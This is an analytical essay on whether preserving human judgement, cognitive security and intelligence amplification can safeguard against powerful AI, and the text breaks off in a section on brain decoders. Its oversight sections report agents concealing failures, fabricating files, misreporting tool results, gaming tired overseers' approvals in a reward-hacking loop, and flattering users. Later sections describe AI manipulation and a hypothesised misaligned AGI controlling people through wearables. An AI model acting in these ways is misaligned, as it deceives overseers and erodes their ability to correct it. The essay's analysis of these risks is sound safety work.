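# Can human thinking be preserved as a safeguard against powerful AI?

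## The claim and its terms

Most work on AI safety is meant to change the machines or the companies that build them. A smaller group of writers focuses on the people who use, supervise and govern AI. They argue that people who can concentrate, reason, weigh evidence and notice their own mistakes help protect against dangerous AI, and that societies should therefore look after those abilities.

The idea draws on three older lines of thought. Researchers have studied how automation affects the people who supervise it since at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge described operators who lose practice as their equipment improves. Lawyers and ethicists have argued for about two decades about a right to control one's own mind. Some writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) hope that more intelligent people would handle dangerous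 technology better. Mass use of AI has brought these lines together. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped produce, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

In its strongest form, the claim is that nearly every safeguard against AI ultimately depends on a person. Somebody has to read the test results, decide whether to believe the warning, vote for the law, refuse the release or switch the system off. If people lose the ability to do these things well, or if someone else gains control over how they do them, the safeguards will still formally exist but stop working. Preserving that ability therefore makes every safeguard that relies on it work better. If people become more capable than they are now, they may also solve problems that nobody can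 solve today. Money and effort spent on human thinking would then count as AI safety work.

The argument depends heavily on its opening premise. If a catastrophe could run its course without any human decision, the rest of the argument would not apply to it.

### The dangers in view

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks. The claim that human thinking can be preserved as a safeguard applies to at least one risk in each category.

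The malfunction at issue is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes correction. This is more likely if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. The report's definition of misalignment, which ASIS International quotes, also covers goals that conflict with the intentions of society at large. The concern is greatest for AGI, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and for superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Some definitions of AGI also include its likely consequences. An *FAQ* on human genetic engineering, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves the term for a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation.

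The danger of malicious use is that people manipulate others with AI, for instance through fraud or propaganda. A misaligned system might also manipulate people for its own ends, so manipulation and loss of control can occur together.

The systemic danger is gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. It can happen without any AI system rebelling. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* describes the feared outcome, in which society's systems no longer depend on human participation and so stop responding to it.

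Different dangers require different things of people who can think for themselves. If a system escapes correction, somebody must notice the problem and have the means to stop it. People must be able to see through manipulation. To avoid gradual disempowerment, they must keep a say in work that machines may do faster and more cheaply, and clear thinking alone may not secure that.

### Three programmes

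People who defend the claim have three quite different projects in mind.

**Preserving ordinary judgement** means keeping the thinking that people already have. The usual setting is human oversight, in which people monitor, check, correct or stop an AI system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, examine the oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little human direction. They argue that the work of overseeing such agents wears down the abilities it requires. Three terms recur in this literature:

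- *Cognitive offloading* is handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a notebook, a search engine or a chatbot. People have always done it, and much of it is harmless.
- *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task.
- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Offloading need not lead to deskilling, and some authors do not see deskilling as the main danger. *Position: AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that the risk lies in unstructured delegation, where an AI system takes over evaluation as well as labour and nobody creates new practices to keep people judging for themselves.

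**Protecting the mind from manipulation and intrusion** addresses a different concern, that a person or system will act on someone's thinking from outside. Manipulation works through words, images and personal contact, while intrusion acts directly on the brain, for example through a device that reads or alters neural signals. Cognitive security is people's ability to keep control of their beliefs and actions when others, including AI systems, try to influence them. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* uses the term slightly differently, to mean the protection of human cognitive processes from hazardous influence, which puts more emphasis on the defences around a person's ability than on the ability itself.

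Cognitive liberty is a proposed right to mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination over one's own mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces the principle through two decades of responses to drugs, neurotechnology and surveillance. A person can hold this right in full and still fall for a fraud, so the right is not itself a defence. The Cognitive Security Task Force's *Rethinking Cognitive Security*, from a Stanford group, considers "liberty", "safety" and "mental privacy" but chooses "security" as the best fit for dangers that include malicious use.

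**Strengthening human thinking beyond its present level** is the most ambitious and most controversial of the three programmes. Human intelligence amplification (HIA) covers any method that would make living or future people substantially more intelligent. tsvibt (2025) states the case most plainly in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, arguing that nobody yet knows how to build an aligned AGI, or how to persuade nearly everyone not to build AGI at all, because nobody has had the right ideas, and that ideas require brainpower. The most discussed method is reprogenetics, biotechnology that would let parents make genomic choices for their future children. The ordinary user's judgement matters less here than in the other two programmes. *New cause area*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post arguing for funding this work, sees a large benefit in having more exceptionally intelligent people, and its author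 writes in the comments that humanity is short of good ideas.

The programmes can conflict. An implant that improved memory would strengthen thinking but also open a route into the brain. *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* (2026) counts brain–computer interfaces among the "chokepoints" through which a hostile power could weaken decision-making or extract intelligence.

Several other names cover overlapping ground:

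- *Cognitive sovereignty*, in *Cognitive Sovereignty*, a preprint on AI-assisted thought, is the capacity to notice when something is displacing one's thinking, to stay connected to how one's beliefs form, and to tell real reasoning from the impression of having reasoned.
- *Cognitive sovereignty*, in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap*, is the capacity of a state or an individual to protect neural processes against unauthorised outside modulation.
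- *Cognitive integrity*, for the Centre for Future Generations, is the capacity to engage autonomously in processes such as attention, decision-making and emotional regulation, and to act on one's own goals without outside systems steering them.
- *Epistemic resilience* has no settled definition. Effective altruists who use the phrase mean roughly that people go on being curious, vetting information and making considered decisions as their use of AI grows.

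The two versions of cognitive sovereignty have little in common beyond the name. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay could lose the version that concerns authorship, even if no one interferes with the student's brain.

### Capacity, skill and disposition

"Thinking" is too loose a word for weighing evidence, because studies of AI and the mind measure very different things under it.

The cognitive capacities at issue are the general abilities to attend, remember, reason, judge evidence and monitor one's own thinking. For example, a person uses working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind and manipulate them, both to follow a legal argument and to cook a complicated meal. A skill is competence at one kind of task, such as reading a scan or reviewing code, and is built by practice. A disposition is a tendency to use one's capacities and skills, such as persistence or the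 willingness to doubt a confident answer.

A person can lack one of the three and still have the others. A radiologist who stops reading scans for five years may lose much of the skill but keep all of the capacity. A reviewer who reasons well and knows the code deeply may approve a faulty change because questioning it would take an hour of unrewarded work. Tiredness is different from all three because it is a temporary state that rest can cure.

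Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a result from the report in which clinicians detected tumours during colonoscopy at a lower rate after several months of working with AI assistance. The lower rate is evidence about a skill, but the clinicians' memory and reasoning may not have changed at all.

Writers on the subject often group skills and dispositions together. Mitchell and colleagues list deskilling, weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and overreliance together as harms to the cognitive capacities that oversight requires. Deskilling concerns a skill, while overreliance is closer to a disposition. Critical thinking involves both, since it requires the ability to find a flaw and the inclination to look for one.

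A decline in general thinking ability would affect everything a person does, including voting and running a government, whereas losing a skill affects only the tasks that require it. Proof of deskilling in one profession is therefore weak evidence that a whole society will think less well. But deskilling can still be enough to undermine oversight within that profession. Mitchell and colleagues treat robust knowledge of the field as a precondition for taking over when automation fails, and reasoning ability can't replace having learned, for example, how a database works.

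The remedies differ too. Practice without AI can maintain a skill, and better incentives may restore the willingness to doubt. Intelligence amplification is meant to greatly increase general capacity, but even *New cause area* considers most of the proposed methods unpromising.

### Four links

To get from a person who thinks well to a catastrophe that does not happen, the argument needs four steps:

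1. People can keep the relevant capacities, or raise them.
2. Those capacities improve performance at the task that matters.
3. Better performance by individuals changes what firms, governments and publics decide.
4. Those decisions avert a catastrophe, and do so in time.

Suppose an engineer at a hospital group supervises an AI agent that is moving patient records to a new database. The agent presents a twelve-step plan and waits for her approval. In this plan, the agent deletes the old records at step nine but doesn't check that the new copies are complete until step eleven.

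To catch this she has to remember the order of the steps and what the agent has already done, know its goal and foresee the side effects. Mitchell and colleagues say such work demands working memory and contextual awareness that current interfaces do not support. If she has approved forty plans since Monday, she may have stopped reading closely, a pattern they call approval fatigue. She may also no longer see at once why the order matters if she has not moved a database herself for two years. The capacity link holds only if rest, training and regular unaided practice keep her able to do the job.

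Even if they do, she may still miss the error, because ability helps only when she has the evidence and uses it. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. If the plan describes step nine as "clean up" and the deletion appears only in the underlying commands, she won't find it by reading the plan, however carefully. She would need to see the commands and have a reason to ask for them.

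If she sees the problem and refuses to approve, her manager, who has a deadline, can turn to a second engineer who approves quickly. Her good judgement then changes nothing, which is why Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to separate the overseer's role from that of anyone who gains by the approval, and to drop targets that punish scrutiny. The link between good judgement and outcomes is even less direct across a whole society. The World Economic Forum's *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* (2026) asserts that economies need workers who can evaluate complex information, that democracies rely on citizens who can tell evidence from persuasion, and that national security increasingly depends on populations that can withstand misinformation. These claims are plausible, but they don't indicate how much a given improvement in citizens' reasoning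 would change what a legislature does about AI.

Her refusal, if it stands, saves the records because the agent waits for an answer. An agent that acted first and reported later would already have deleted them. Losing a hospital group's records would be bad, but far less severe than human extinction. The last link requires a decision that is on the causal path to the catastrophe and is made before the harm becomes irreversible.

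The other programmes use the same links with different contents. If someone had tampered with the agent so that it gave a fluent but false account of why the deletion was safe, the engineer would have needed cognitive security as well as attention. Intelligence amplification barely involves her. Its proponents hope that abler researchers would learn to design systems that can be trusted with the records, or would see that some systems are too dangerous to build, and that companies and governments would listen to them. The problem of time is acute for this programme because children born with the help of reprogenetics would need decades to grow up and enter research.

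Because each step depends on the earlier ones, moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about a 24% chance (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). These figures are only an illustration, and real effects come in degrees. But even strong evidence for the first step, the focus of most discussion of AI and cognition, cannot establish the other three.

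### How much the claim promises

A defender of human thinking may be offering a sufficient safeguard, a useful extra layer, or something worth having whatever its effect on risk.

A sufficient safeguard would prevent catastrophe on its own. Hardly anyone promises one. The closest is the view, which tsvibt attributes to the prominent AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that intelligence amplification is perhaps the main way to avoid extinction by AGI, but even this view assumes that something else has delayed AGI first. *New cause area* likewise ranks a pause or slowdown first and treats amplification as the long-term way out that a pause would make possible.

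An extra layer only has to lower the risk somewhat, alongside technical work and law. The position of Mitchell and colleagues fits this description. They reject the idea that better-aligned systems will soon make oversight unnecessary, and they do not think any single measure is enough to keep oversight sound. *New cause area* guesses that reaching strong amplification in forty years instead of fifty might cut existential risk by about one percentage point, which would be a great deal if correct. A layer can also do harm. A company could use its human reviewers as a reason to leave a dangerous system unrepaired, and tsvibt accepts the objection that some of the abler people would go to work on building AGI. The case for a layer therefore has to compare its net effect with what the same money and attention would achieve elsewhere.

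The third kind of claim does not depend on any view about catastrophe. The Centre for Future Generations grounds cognitive integrity in European rights to dignity, mental integrity and freedom of thought, which would matter even if AI threatened no one's survival. *New cause area* makes a similar point about reprogenetics, which could spare families disease. Evidence that people value their independence of mind, or suffer when they lose it, supports claims of this kind but has almost no bearing on extinction. Teaching children to check a chatbot's sources may be well worth the money, and someone who doubts every link after the first could still vote to fund it.

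## The case for keeping human judgement in practice

Safety plans for AI rely on people at many points. Agents ask their users to approve actions, chatbot companies tell people to check important answers, and laws require somebody with the power to override a system. The case for preserving ordinary judgement is that this oversight takes skill and attention, and using AI wears both down, so the safeguard weakens as people use the systems it is meant to control. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer".

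They also explain why developers can't do all the checking in advance. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

### The irony of automation

The older half of the argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper on industrial plants and flight decks. Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its human operators unreliable, yet they leave those operators every task they can't work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

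Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation removes that practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while an unpractised one tends to overshoot and make it swing around the target. Knowledge also fades without use, which Bainbridge illustrates with school subjects that readers passed and have not thought about since. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, and those who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to find out. An operator who has to act on an alarm at once does not have that time. Emergencies tend to call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average but has less because of disuse.

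A loss of skill can go unnoticed during the first generation of supervisors. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, and that later operators would not have those skills. Software may now be in a similar position, since many of the engineers who review code from AI agents learned to program without such agents. Mitchell and colleagues worry that beginners may never learn the foundations.

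Watching for faults is hard even for skilled operators. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Plants therefore need alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

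Bainbridge's bleakest point concerns a problem that remains even when operators stay in practice. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and has little basis for doing so if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and training would not change that.

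### From control rooms to AI agents

Agents make the supervisor's job harder, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Users are expected to grant permissions, judge accuracy and foresee side effects while trying to get their own work done. The material to review includes the agent's written reasoning, its choice of tools and the messages between its components. The system produces this material faster than anyone can read it, and some of it changes or disappears. Agents also invent tools that don't exist, misreport what real tools returned and sometimes conceal failures. Unlike a faulty gauge in a control room, an agent can give a fluent explanation for a false report.

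Mitchell and colleagues support their claim that use wears people down with studies of skill loss and critical thinking, among them an observational study and a systematic review, and with first-person accounts, including a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. The accounts make it credible that some overseers find the work stultifying, but they can't establish how many do. Much of the research concerns people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, while the slogan is about people who supervise AI. Someone running a coding agent does both, but a dedicated reviewer who spends the day looking for faults, and still does some of the underlying work by hand, might stay in practice.

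### How weak oversight could train the next system

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that poor oversight could make later systems worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, rewarding the outputs that people prefer. They often evaluate deployed agents by similar signals, such as how many tasks an agent completes and how often users object. The proposed feedback loop has four steps:

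1. An overseer who is tired or out of touch with the work stops examining plans closely and approves those that read well.
2. The developer counts each approval as a success.
3. Training on those successes makes the system more likely to produce whatever people approve quickly, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
4. These outputs give overseers less to question, so scrutiny falls further.

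This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the approval that developers measure differs from what they want, which is correct action that somebody has examined. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and here the human judge is the part of the reward mechanism that the system can exploit.

In the earlier example, an engineer's agent plans to delete the old patient records before checking the copies. The agent could describe that plan openly or label the deletion "clean up". As an invented illustration, the engineer rejects the open version 90% of the time and the vague one 60% of the time when she is alert, but only 70% and 10% of the time when she is tired. The vague version's advantage in approvals is then 30 points when she is alert and 60 points when she is tired, so training on the tired approvals would reward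 vagueness about twice as strongly. If she approved everything, both versions would earn the same reward and training would not favour vagueness, though she would also catch nothing. The example shows that the loop is most harmful when overseers are still somewhat attentive.

A system might also learn which failures people tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. They also cite research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic models, which validate users more often than human judges would. Each finding supports one part of the loop. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and they cite no study that follows it from worn-out overseers through to a worse model.

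Developers could interrupt this loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure of oversight quality before training on them. Many are also replacing human ratings with feedback from other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason to doubt that human feedback will keep systems on course, but it also makes the loop less of a threat, because tired users supply a smaller share of the training signal.

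### Remedies for developers and deployers

Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Developers would deliberately add friction to the interface. They might ask users to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, to guard against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They might also ask users at risky moments what evidence would change their minds, or block a consequential step until somebody has explicitly verified it.

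Friction at every step would exhaust people, so developers would also have the agent interrupt them less often. They would set fixed limits on what the agent may do without permission and have it finish a logical unit of work before asking for review. The interface would then show all the changes together, which helps the user regain awareness of what the agent is doing. Software would check anything that requires no judgement. In the hospital example, a program could compare the old and new records more reliably than the engineer, and she would decide whether to delete anything at all.

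Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. This is hard to ask of companies that market their agents as fast. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may also dislike designs that reduce their overreliance.

Deploying organisations would enforce breaks, split long periods of oversight into shifts, and rotate staff between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They would train overseers to recognise when their attention is flagging. Staff would also regularly do the underlying work without AI, so that somebody in the organisation always understands it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice instead. She added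 that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Employers could also test whether oversight is working by planting known errors in an agent's output. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays. A reviewer who misses a planted error might get a break or more training. But Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling reviewers straight away that an error was a test might reduce this loss of trust.

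Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people can game the measures. If an employer tracks minutes per approval, for instance, a reviewer can leave the window open and do something else. Most of the remedies come from research on many kinds of automation, and a few are new. Mitchell and colleagues ask other researchers to evaluate them for agents, so the remedies should be treated as reasonable candidates that still need testing.

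One of the three objections they answer is that users will adapt to agents, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns material for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for research on cognition to keep up. That is a good reason not to wait, but it does not show that adaptation will fail, and rotation and skill practice are themselves ways of adapting.

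Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that people rarely study explanations in detail and may trust a system more because it offers them. No interface can eliminate the fatigue of a long session. The last objection is that better alignment will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on human preferences can't produce them if the people giving the preferences have stopped looking closely.

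### What European law asks of overseers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, imposes a duty of human oversight on "high-risk" systems, a legal category made up of listed uses and of AI in certain regulated products. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

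- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

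Most of these duties concern what the system lets overseers do. An overseer can know about automation bias and still fall into it. Article 14 doesn't mention practice without AI or any test of whether overseers catch errors. Article 26 comes closer to addressing skill. As reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, it requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could read "necessary competence" to include skills that staff keep in practice, but the paragraph doesn't make that explicit.

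Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

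The same law softened a more general duty on companies, from ensuring that their staff are sufficiently literate in AI to taking measures to support that literacy. Mitchell and colleagues defend oversight partly by saying that regulations "applicable now" require it, but that is more than a year too early for Article 14. Even once Article 14 applies, an agent that moves records between databases would probably not count as high-risk, so the article might not help the hospital engineer.

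### A naval precedent

Some institutions have already made the effort to keep an old skill as a fallback. In 1998 the US Naval Academy announced that it would drop its course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun, moon and stars. Satellite navigation (GPS) was far more accurate and took much less work. The academy brought the subject back in the 2015–16 academic year because officers worried that an enemy could hack or jam GPS and leave ships without a backup.

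The Navy's reasoning also applies to keeping human judgement in practice, because a superior system can fail or come under attack, and people can't improvise a difficult skill on the day they need it. But the comparison makes the case for human judgement look stronger than it is in some respects. A ship's crew in open water usually has time to take a sighting and work out a position, while an AI agent can delete a database in seconds. The stars also provide an answer independent of GPS, and an overseer may have nothing comparable to consult. One course at the academy wouldn't be enough, because Bainbridge's account of memory implies that an officer who learned the method at twenty and never used it again would have lost much of it by forty.

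### Is unaided thinking the right thing to protect?

Some philosophers would say that this programme protects the wrong thing. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook instead of remembering it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argued that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that AI continues the habit.

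In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) apply similar ideas to safety. They note that people have always relied on external aids for memory and calculation, and that this has often reorganised and specialised mental work without causing it to decline. They want designers to treat a person and an AI system as one unit and to look for safety in how the two regulate each other.

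One objection is that testing people without AI is like testing an accountant without a spreadsheet. If a reviewer finds more faults with an AI assistant than alone, then regular unaided practice takes working hours and may protect an ability nobody needs. This is a strong objection to a general wish to keep people thinking without help. It also explains why a lower score on an unaided test need not mean that someone has become worse at the job.

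Even if an AI system can become part of its user's thinking, it cannot be the only check on itself when it may be the hazard. Otto's notebook doesn't rewrite its own entries, but an AI system might mislead its user through error or misalignment. A user who had absorbed it into their thinking would then be judging the system partly by its own output. Clark and Chalmers counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he trusts what is written in it more or less automatically. In an overseer, that kind of trust is automation bias, and the better an AI system meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions for belonging to the mind, the less its user will check it.

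Defenders of the extended mind can accept much of this. Clark himself thinks people need to become better at judging what to trust and when. Gutoreva and colleagues regard generative AI as different from earlier aids because it evaluates evidence and recommends actions. They ask for justifications, signals of uncertainty and diverse sources, and they also don't want people to defer to a single machine.

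The reply shows that a system shouldn't be relied on to check itself, but not that the second check must be an unaided person. That check could be a different AI system, a simple program that counts records, or a backup that the agent can't reach. Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggest "guardian agents" that would watch for failing oversight. An unaided person isn't necessarily independent either. If the engineer's only evidence is the agent's summary, she depends on the agent however well she reasons. Naval officers with sextants also used tools, including accurate clocks and printed tables. The position they calculated was independent because those tools did not rely on satellites.

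Using independent tools still requires human judgement. Two AI models with similar training may make the same mistake, and someone has to suspect it. When two checks disagree, a person must decide which to believe or have written a rule for deciding beforehand. The engineer needs to know enough about databases to ask for a record count, understand what a mismatch means and refuse the deletion until someone explains it. She could do all of that with plenty of help from software, and she would not need to practise migrating a whole hospital's records by hand. If a future agent's work were so far beyond her that she could not tell which check to ask for, she would face Bainbridge's impossible task, and more practice would not help.

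## The case for protecting minds from manipulation and intrusion

An overseer who has kept her skills can still fail if someone else controls what she believes. A persuasive AI agent might talk the hospital engineer into approving a deletion she would otherwise refuse, and her practice with databases might not protect her. Writers who worry about this make two arguments. The argument from cognitive security is that AI may become able to persuade, deceive or destabilize almost anyone, so developers and regulators should test its effects on users and limit them. The argument from cognitive liberty is that people have a right to mental privacy and freedom of thought, which the law should protect whether or not violating it could lead to catastrophe.

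### Cognitive security

jsteinhardt (2026), in *Cognitive Security as an AI Safety Cause Area*, a post of 25 May on the forum LessWrong, describes several ways in which people could lose control of their beliefs and actions. AI could become very good at persuading people of arbitrary positions. Talking to it could make people lose touch with reality. It could also become very effective at blackmail, or at producing convincing false information.

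Each danger except blackmail already has real examples. Leading models already match human persuaders on political issues, and further training makes them more persuasive. Some people with no history of mental illness have reportedly developed delusions after long chatbot conversations. A finance employee at the engineering firm Arup wired $25.6 million to scammers who used live deepfaked video to impersonate the chief financial officer and other staff.

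These cases don't yet show that nearly everyone is at risk. The Arup employee fell for a disguise that a phone call to the real officer might have exposed. The reports of delusions don't show how common the delusions are, or how many of those users would have become ill anyway. jsteinhardt accepts that many of the effects now fall on children, old people and people with existing mental health problems, but forecasts that more people will become vulnerable as AI improves, and in the worst case everyone.

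One reason to take the forecast seriously is that AI might become more manipulative without anyone intending it. Ginis and Klein, a mathematician and a co-founder of the group Public AI, argue this in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Standaard*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software without being explicitly trained to do so. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Ginis and Klein infer that better language and reasoning will also make AI better at influencing people. The analogy is imperfect because a program can check immediately whether a software attack worked, while people change their minds slowly and for many reasons. But recommendation systems do get quick feedback on attention, and they have learned from billions of interactions what keeps people watching.

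jsteinhardt wants independent evaluations of AI systems, clearer liability for harm, and disclosure of what developers reward in training and how their models behave in long conversations. Ginis and Klein would add a shared registry of known manipulation techniques, like the databases that security engineers keep of software flaws.

### From child safety to existential risk

A LessWrong post claims a "fairly direct" line from protecting children today to preventing existential catastrophe later. It argues that child safety advocates would be strong political allies because they were the main group that blocked a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the United States. It also argues that if AI can exploit adults, it can exploit children too, and that regulators need much the same institutions to protect both.

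If a system could manipulate any adult, tests of its effects on children would probably reveal a problem, so child safety work could provide an early warning. But harm to children does not show that the same system could manipulate a safety engineer or a minister. The Centre for Future Generations narrows this gap by treating all users as vulnerable to a degree that depends on age, mental health and circumstances, rather than treating vulnerability as the fixed status of certain groups. Even so, somebody would have to measure how much vulnerability varies between users.

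The institutional part of the claim is stronger. An agency that had access to models and knew how to measure the effects of long conversations could use that access and knowledge to protect adults too, although age limits and parental controls would not carry over to them.

Manipulation, even if widespread, could lead to an existential catastrophe only if it reached the people whose decisions keep a dangerous system in check, or enough voters to change what those people do. Montes focuses on this step in *The First Infrastructure of Intelligence*, asking whether the people and organisations that set an AI system's objectives, interpret the evidence and authorise action can still exercise judgement.

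### The trouble with simulated people

Testing a chatbot's effects on real people is slow, so jsteinhardt proposes using simulated users to compare models quickly, with large human studies to check the simulations. Commenters on the post warned that a good simulation of how AI affects people would also show how to use AI to influence them. One commenter added that a useful test must detect dangerous effects without giving developers a score to improve on.

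The reply in the discussion was that the simulations need only reproduce short-term reactions, which an unscrupulous company could already learn to produce by experimenting on its own users, so simulations would mostly help outside evaluators, who have no users. This is convincing for a company with hundreds of millions of customers, but less so for a propaganda agency with a capable model and no audience to practise on, or for a misaligned system that could run thousands of trial conversations unobserved. Evaluators could reduce the risk by keeping their simulators private and publishing only the results.

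Simulations can't show how months of chatbot use affect someone. One commenter doubted that many people would join a study that exposed them to something likely to cause delusions. Researchers could avoid this problem by paying a random group of chatbot users to stop, as economists have done with Facebook users, and comparing them with those who continue. Such a study would measure harm from products already in use, so its results would come too late to stop a dangerous release.

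### Cognitive liberty

Cognitive liberty protects people from interference. In *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI* (2023), the legal scholar Nita Farahany holds that it also leaves them free to use technologies that change their brains. Cognitive liberty therefore does not justify banning implants or chatbots, and it can conflict with cognitive security when someone freely chooses a product that makes them easier to manipulate.

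Farahany applies the right to chatbots as well as brain devices, because persuasive machine-generated text can exploit people's biases. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, bases a similar position on freedom of thought, which international treaties already protect. She takes this freedom to include forming opinions without interference, keeping one's thoughts private and being protected from manipulation. She objects that companies face no clear limits on interfering with mental autonomy, and that AI agents owe their users no duty of loyalty. Her objection about limits applies more to the United States than to the European Union, which has banned some manipulative AI.

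In *The real long-term dangers of AI*, Bailey and Schneider argue that people should stop fighting over "Terminator"-style scenarios and focus on harm to the mind, including to the freedom to think. In an interview with Markowitz, Schneider describes the threat as "megasystems" of interacting AIs that nobody can predict or stop. She also warns of a loss of intellectual diversity.

People's thinking could become more alike even if nobody were manipulating them. If most people developed and checked their ideas with a few similar models, they might all overlook the same things. Society would then be bad at noticing errors that the models shared, so safety researchers have reason to care about intellectual diversity. This doesn't establish that harm to the mind is the greater danger, because a system that escaped control could also kill people who thought freely.

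### The Cognitive Fortress Mandate

A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum ties mental privacy directly to survival. The Cognitive Fortress Mandate (2025) drew no comments, but it spells out a connection that most advocates of cognitive liberty leave vague. Its author reasons as follows:

1. An AGI, company or government that sought maximum efficiency would treat free will as a flaw.
2. Exterminating people would be wasteful, so a misaligned AGI would control them instead, through devices that read and influence their mental states. Augmented-reality headsets, smart headphones and other wearables would come first.
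3. Once in control, it could discard anyone it considered redundant.
4. Laws that secure freedom of thought are therefore a defence against mass death.

The mandate would require makers to encrypt everything these devices transmit. It would make it a felony to put unsolicited emotional or commercial content into a person's augmented experience, and it would open the core software to public audit.

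Permanent control over humanity would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so the worry is coherent. But the argument's second step assumes that people would be worth controlling. If machines could do all the useful work, a misaligned AGI would have little reason to keep a compliant population. The argument also moves too quickly from reading a mental state to controlling it. A headset that detects boredom doesn't control its wearer's decisions, and the wearer can take it off. Control would become irreversible only if people no longer wanted to remove their devices or were forced to keep them on.

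The remedies also have gaps. Encryption protects data as it travels between devices, but a device must decrypt the data to use it, so a dishonest manufacturer or an AI system running the device could still see everything. The mandate is meant to make total control the most inefficient and illegal option for a superintelligence, but prison and fines deter only those whom a court can punish. The proposal is more persuasive about governments and companies, since encryption and public audits would make it harder for them to secretly monitor people through wearable devices.

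### What brain decoders can read

How soon this could matter depends partly on what information machines can extract from a brain. Implants record from electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up faint electrical signals through the scalp, using sensors that can fit in a headband. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields but needs a specialised scanner and a shielded room. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in the brain while a person lies in a large scanner.

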